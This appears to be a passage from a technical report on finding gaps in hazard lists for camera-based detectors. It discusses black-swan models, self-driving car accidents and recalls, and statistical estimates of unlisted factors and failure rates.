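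The four engineers in the earlier example scored their concern separately, but they agreed on likelihood and severity as a group. The glider pilot among them might have given circling gliders a higher severity in private. If each engineer had written down their scores before the discussion, any such difference would have been visible. Given Asch's result, it might also help to invite a second glider pilot, who could support the first.

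Overconfidence, where experts give ranges that are too narrow, has the best-tested remedies, because Cooke and others could test weighting experts and combining their full probability distributions on hundreds of questions with known answers. There is no comparable test for hazard lists, where the main danger is an omitted hazard.

### When a known danger counts for nothing

*A Black Swan Hypothesis*, which Hyunin Lee and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, argues that black swans can arise even in an unchanging world, because people misjudge both how bad an event would be and how likely it is. It gives a mathematical account of how such misjudgement can produce black swans, which people often assume come from a changing world.

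One of its examples is the death of Victor Prather in 1961, after a successful high-altitude balloon flight to test a space suit. After landing in the ocean, Prather opened the faceplate of his helmet to breathe fresh air, then slipped while attaching himself to a rescue line. The suit filled with water and he drowned. The planners had treated an open faceplate as a minor detail.

The model represents each error with a function. The value distortion function, u, turns a real gain or loss into a perceived one. It makes small losses feel larger than they are, but each further unit of loss adds less, so very large losses can seem smaller than they are. The probability distortion function, w, turns real probabilities into perceived ones. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, but for losses it lowers small probabilities and raises large ones.

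Suppose the aircraft team is deciding whether to test its detector under a high summer sun. The numbers are invented, and all amounts are in thousands of dollars. The test costs 16 and would remove a 1 per cent chance of a collision that costs 250,000. Let the team perceive a loss of x as

u(−x) = −10√x,

so that 16 feels like 40 and 250,000 feels like 5,000. Let w turn any probability below 2 per cent into zero.

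| | Correct view | Distorted loss only | Distorted probability only | Both distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the test | 16 | 40 | 16 | 40 |
| Cost of a collision | 250,000 | 5,000 | 250,000 | 5,000 |
| Probability of a collision | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of not testing | 2,500 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision | Test | Test | Don't test | Don't test |

With both distortions, the team saves 16 and takes on an average loss of 2,500.

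The definition of a black swan has two conditions. The real loss must exceed the perceived loss by more than a chosen amount, C, and the event must have a small positive probability, below a chosen limit ε, that the person treats as zero. Here the two losses differ by 245,000 and the probability is 0.01. With C = 100,000 and ε = 0.02, the collision meets both conditions. (The paper applies w to cumulative probabilities, but with only one bad outcome this makes no difference.)

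The model also implies that experience alone does not correct the error. People who interpret all their evidence through the two distortions will become more certain of their distorted view as they collect more data. For example, a team that dismisses every missed aircraft near a smear as a fluke will not learn from another thousand flights unless it changes how it interprets the evidence.

The evidence that people distort losses in this way is mixed, even within the paper. In its insurance example, people face a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, an average loss of 10, and most would pay 15 to avoid it. They seem to give the rare loss too much weight, whereas the model's curves for losses imply that they would refuse the insurance. The paper also mentions that news coverage can make people overestimate the chance of a plane crash, while workers who have never seen an accident may underestimate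 their own risk of one, but the model describes only underestimation.

The definition is also narrow because it requires both errors. The aircraft team gave the smeared window the highest severity score, so it did not underestimate the loss. It may have underestimated the probability, and the table shows that this error alone is enough to cause a bad decision. The smeared window is an example of Aven's known but dismissed events, yet it does not meet the paper's definition.

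The model also does not cover events that a person has not thought of at all. It assumes that people consider all the situations that can occur and misjudge only their value and likelihood. The paper suggests adding any situation that a person has not perceived, with a probability of zero. But it gives the added situation its true loss, so the situation fails the definition's condition on losses. The zero probability is also artificial. Before anyone mentioned merged glider tracks, the aircraft team had no estimate of their probability that it could have re-examined.

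Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, build on the model and argue that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems. They rely on a weaker result, which shows that some distortion of values and probabilities would lead to a disastrous choice in a world with at least three situations and two steps, but not that people have that distortion. They recommend repeatedly exposing systems to rare events under controlled conditions so that developers can correct their picture of the world, but acknowledge that some black swans remain unknown unknowns.

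## What expert lists miss: accidents and statistical estimates

A team can find gaps in its list by comparing what went wrong in accidents with what people had written down beforehand. It can also use statistics to estimate roughly how much is missing, but not to identify the missing factors.

### Accidents and recalls on the road

Camera-based aircraft detectors have hardly any service record, so the cases here involve cars.

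The software in Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car killed her in Tempe in 2018. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software changed its classification of her several times but never classified her as a pedestrian. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the design did not consider jaywalkers. That finding seems slightly too strong, because the NTSB also explains that the software could predict such a crossing for anyone it continuously classified as a pedestrian.

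The city had also considered that people might cross outside the crosswalk. Four signs on the median told them to use it, though a brick pattern beside the signs looked like a footpath. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day on about 500 feet of that road, though a nearby musical event had probably raised the number. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated" risk from its software's limitations, including this one.

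Perception was only part of the failure. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but held back the brakes for a second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. It had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber had removed the second operator, and the remaining one looked down for five of the last six seconds while her phone streamed a television show. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, point out that the NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

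In May 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because some had driven into chains, gates and similar barriers. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had cited seven such collisions, and Waymo reported nine more. None caused injuries. In its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or responded to them. Waymo also says it had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement when NHTSA began its inquiry in May 2024. But the first collision that NHTSA cited was in December 2022, so Waymo may have learned of the problem from the collisions.

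Waymo's cars had a more persistent problem with closed freeway lanes. In April 2026 six drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the May events: a perception failure, in which the software did not recognise the construction zone, or the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

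Waymo had updated every affected car by 29 June. Its cars still entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a marked construction zone on 9 November. California then banned its cars from freeways, and Waymo withdrew from freeways in the rest of the country. The resulting recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

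The other recall that day followed a crash at a junction where police were directing traffic. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* dates it to 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly at an officer's signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer. When the traffic cleared, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. The software had recognised the signal but did not keep obeying it while the officer was out of sight.

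The low sun in the example register also has a real counterpart. NHTSA is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, of Teslas using Full Self-Driving, which a human driver must supervise. It is concerned that the system fails to detect when conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust reduce its cameras' visibility, and therefore fails to warn the driver. NHTSA describes these conditions as relatively common. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, and added a check for poor visibility as part of that change, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. Tesla had evidently thought of the danger, but its safeguard may have been too weak.

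### Failures that a perception list would not prevent

Some recent incidents look like perception failures but are not. In late 2025, Waymo recalled software that had made cars stop for a school bus and then drive off too early. The cars had responded to the bus but wrongly concluded that they were in its way, as Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In April 2026, a Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of road and slowed down but did not stop, a failure of response described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

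People can also give the car wrong information. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether there was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB.

A list of perception factors would not have prevented any of these, so it would be unfair to count them as omissions. But a team that analyses only perception should make sure that somebody else is analysing the rest.

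### Whose surprise was it?

Aven separates surprises into those unknown to everybody, those known to others but not to the analysts, and those the analysts knew about but dismissed as too improbable. The public documents do not include the companies' factor lists, so the classifications below are tentative.

| Case | Factor | Sign of earlier knowledge | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | A person crossing away from a crosswalk | City signs, and partial provision in Uber's design | Known and underestimated |
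| Barriers | A chain or gate across the road | Waymo had identified the problem by May 2024, perhaps from collisions | Known to others at first |
| Freeways, spring 2026 | Closed lanes and ramps | Closures are common, and the Phoenix ones were planned | Known and underestimated |
| Freeways, autumn 2026 | Closed lanes | Waymo's own recall in the summer | Known and underestimated |
| Police officer | A signal that still applies when the officer is hidden | Human drivers know this | Known to others |
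| Tesla | Glare, fog and dust | Tesla had built a check for poor visibility | Known and underestimated |

"Underestimated" is weaker than the outright dismissal in Aven's third type. In most of these cases, the companies seem to have known about the factor but trusted their safeguards too much. If so, better tests of those safeguards would have helped more than longer lists.

Every case in the table was known to someone, but this is weak evidence that events unknown to everyone are rare. After a crash, people look for a cause they can name. If an odd combination of pixels made a network miss a barrier, the recall notice might still describe the event as a collision with a gate.

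The type also depends on how broadly one describes the event. Everyone knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, so that description makes the accident look like negligence. Perhaps nobody had imagined a person with a bicycle whose classification kept changing in software that discarded her earlier movements with every change, so this narrower description makes it look like bad luck.

A list of 104 broad factors will contain something that resembles almost any accident, so a broad entry can look like a prediction in hindsight. Before the accident, the team would have had to pick out the relevant factor from hundreds of others that never caused one. Readers of an accident report can easily overlook this and conclude that any competent team would have listed the factor. A fairer test is to look for an entry dated before the accident and check what it said, how the engineers rated it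 and what they did about it. The reviewer should also count similar entries that came to nothing.

### Two lists and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. A similar calculation works for lists of factors. Suppose two teams separately analyse the aircraft detector. The first lists 40 factors and the second lists 30, with 20 in common.

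The first team found 20 of the second team's 30 factors, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the factors there are, its 40 factors imply a total of

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

Together the teams listed 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different factors, and an estimated 10 or so more are on neither list. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the number of unlisted factors could be anywhere from 0 to about 20 by chance alone.

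The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, that every factor is equally easy to find, and that a reviewer can tell when two entries mean the same thing. If one team writes "glare" and the other writes "low sun", a careless reviewer could overlook the match. Missing 5 of the 20 matches would raise the estimated total from 60 to 80.

Shared training has the opposite effect and is probably the bigger problem. Engineers who have taken the same courses and read the same checklists will list the same obvious factors, and the large overlap makes both lists look nearly complete. Suppose there are really 150 factors. Both teams always find 18 obvious ones. Of the other 132, the first team finds 22 and the second finds 12, with no connection between their choices. They would then share about

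22 × 12 ÷ 132 = 2

of the obscure factors. The lists would again have 40 and 30 entries with 20 in common, and the formula would again give 60, but 100 factors would be unlisted instead of 10.

The two hospital teams that both overlooked missed doses show that shared blind spots occur in practice. Choosing teams with different backgrounds, such as perception engineers and glider pilots, reduces this problem but can make the estimate too high if each team lists mainly what it knows best. Either way, the method cannot count factors that neither team could have thought of.

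### How often the next surprise will be new

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed an estimate that uses a log of events instead of two lists. Suppose engineers have logged 200 surprises from the aircraft detector and sorted them into kinds. Sixty of the surprises are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is

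60 ÷ 200 = 0.3, or 30 per cent.

Of the 200 surprises in the log, 60 are each the only one of their kind. Each of those 60, or 30 per cent of the total, would have been new if it had come last.

If the detector produces one surprise every 50 flight hours, the engineers can expect a new kind about every 170 hours. They can't tell from the estimate how dangerous that new kind will be or how many unseen kinds there are. The 30 per cent could come from a few fairly common kinds or from thousands of very rare ones.

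The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers sort their log. If they merged 30 of the 60 single entries into ten broader kinds with three entries each, the estimate would drop to 15 per cent, even though the detector had not changed. Engineers should therefore settle the categories before calculating the estimate, and should put two surprises in separate categories if they would need different repairs.

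The method assumes that surprises occur independently, but seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes on the same day. Logging them as one event would keep that kind of surprise among those seen only once, where it probably belongs, whereas logging them as seven would make it look well known.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the detector has completed n flights without a serious failure. If each flight has the same probability p of a failure, and flights are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

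(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

By the rule of three, after 3,000 flights without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 1,000 flights. If the true rate were higher, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

The Tempe accident shows how little a clean record can prove. The NTSB reports that Uber's test fleet had travelled that route, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times. Uber's records for the 18 months before the accident list 37 crashes and incidents, but none in which a test car hit a pedestrian. That is about 560,000 miles without a pedestrian death, so the upper bound is

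3 ÷ 560,000,

or about one death per 187,000 miles. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal event per 100 million miles, according to Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Uber's record was therefore consistent with a rate of pedestrian deaths more than 500 times as high as the human rate for all fatalities.

Under the rule of three, showing that a vehicle matches the human fatality rate would take 300 million miles without a death. Showing a modest improvement would take many more miles, because some fatal crashes will probably occur during testing. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, write that such testing requires billions of miles and endangers the public.

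The bound is too optimistic when trials are not independent. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly once a day for 30 days of settled weather. If all 3,000 flights are independent, the upper bound is one failure in 1,000 flights. But if the weather determines whether the detector fails, the team has effectively seen closer to 30 trials, and the bound is about one in 10. The rule also assumes that someone would notice a failure, which may not be true when a missed aircraft passes harmlessly.

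### When fixing surprises barely helps

Engineers usually respond to a surprise by fixing its cause and testing again. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that this may achieve very little if there are many kinds of surprise, each very rare. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise every million miles on average.

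| | Few kinds | Many rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Share of kinds seen in 1 billion miles of testing | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after repairs | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

Each car has about 1,000 surprises during the test. The first car's surprises come from the same 100 problems, and engineers can repair them all. The second car's come from nearly 1,000 different problems. After engineers repair all of these, about 99,000 remain, and the car is only 1 per cent better. Koopman calls this pattern a heavy tail because the many rare problems at the end of the distribution together account for much of the risk.

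Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on one slide, and the example does not show that real roads are like the second car's world. A team can use the Good-Turing estimate to find out which case is closer to its own. The first car's log would contain almost no kinds of surprise recorded only once, so the chance that the next surprise would be a new kind is close to zero. In the second car's log, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, which gives an estimate of 99 per cent. The aircraft team's estimate of 30 per cent is between the two. If the team perfectly repaired every kind of surprise in its log, surprises would still occur at about 30 per cent of the original rate.

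It is optimistic to assume that every repair works perfectly. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns that retraining a model on a rare case may not correct the model's error on that case. Waymo's closed-lane incidents and school-bus violations both continued after software updates. NHTSA is investigating the school-bus recall because most of the incidents occurred after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

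Experts can find more problems by generalising from one surprise to a class of similar ones, as *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) also recommends. Suppose each of the 1,000 problems found with the second car led engineers to 49 related ones, with no overlap. They could then repair 50,000 problems instead of 1,000, and the distance between surprises would double to 2 million miles. The same amount of testing would reduce the risk much more, but half of the risk would remain.

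This is also a difficulty for safety standards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) observes that the terminology in current industry standards emphasises reducing risk from specifically identified hazards. The second car's engineers could identify and remove 1,000 hazards without making it noticeably safer.

Surprises are even harder to list when they combine familiar things. Koopman gives the example of a person touching a stop sign. If the sign's pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. Any reasonable training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include this combination. The hidden police officer was a similar case, in which ordinary traffic passed in front of an ordinary signal.

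### The curse of rarity

Even a factor on every expert's list can be hard for a model to learn, because dangerous events are so rare that most available data contain little information about them. Liu and Feng call this the "curse of rarity."

Their argument concerns the way a neural network learns. At each step, the training procedure calculates how each example would change the network's parameters, then averages these changes over a batch of n examples. Suppose only a small share of the examples, ρ, is relevant to safety. The changes from the ordinary examples cancel out on average, but individually they vary, so they add noise to the result. Liu and Feng compare the variance of this average with the variance it would have if the procedure set all the ordinary changes to zero:

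variance with ordinary examples ≥ variance without them ÷ ρ.

If one example in a million is relevant, ρ is 0.000001 and the variance is at least a million times as large. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so the procedure would need about a million times as many examples to learn equally reliably.

The factor of a million holds only if ordinary examples change the network as much, on average, as the relevant ones do. Liu and Feng say this is most plausible at the start of training. Later, once the network handles ordinary scenes well, they will usually change it little, so the penalty should be smaller.

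The obvious remedy is to train mainly on relevant examples, but someone first has to identify them. According to Liu and Feng, the network needs near misses as well as crashes to learn what successful avoidance looks like. Engineers can render thousands of examples of any factor on an expert list, but the training data stay as sparse as before for factors that nobody has listed.

There are too many combinations of conditions to cover, and rarity also makes this problem worse. Liu and Feng note that in most research on unbalanced image data, common classes are less than about 1,000 times as frequent as rare ones, which is far from a million to one.

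### When the world changes

All of these estimates assume that the future resembles the period in which the team collected its evidence. But the surroundings or the system itself can change, or someone can decide to use the system somewhere new.

The two-team estimate covers only factors that existed when the teams wrote their lists. If a new type of air taxi enters service the following year, the estimated total of 60 does not include its unfamiliar outline.

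The Good-Turing estimate becomes too low for the same reason. Suppose 10 per cent of next year's surprises come from things that did not exist when the engineers kept their log, and the rest follow the old pattern. The probability that the next surprise is of a new kind is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37,

or 37 per cent instead of 30.

The rule of three can fail more abruptly when a change to the system makes earlier trials irrelevant. After 30,000 failure-free flights, the upper bound is one failure in 10,000 flights. If the team then installs a new network and completes 600 failure-free flights, those flights alone support a bound of only one in 200. Waymo's school-bus problem shows why earlier trials may not count. Its cars had for some time had a feature that moved them out of a bus's way, but the dangerous behaviour appeared only after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted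 other road users' actions.

Change also makes Koopman's problem worse, since new kinds of surprise can appear as quickly as engineers fix the old ones. It can worsen the curse of rarity too, because the few relevant examples a team has collected may go out of date before it has enough to train on.

A team can watch for this by calculating a separate Good-Turing estimate for each period, using the same categories and about the same number of surprises each time. The team then compares each estimate with the share of surprises in the next period that are new, meaning that their kind did not appear in any earlier period. If the estimate was 30 per cent and 45 of the next 100 surprises are new, something has probably changed, and the team should reopen its factor list before relying on any older figures.
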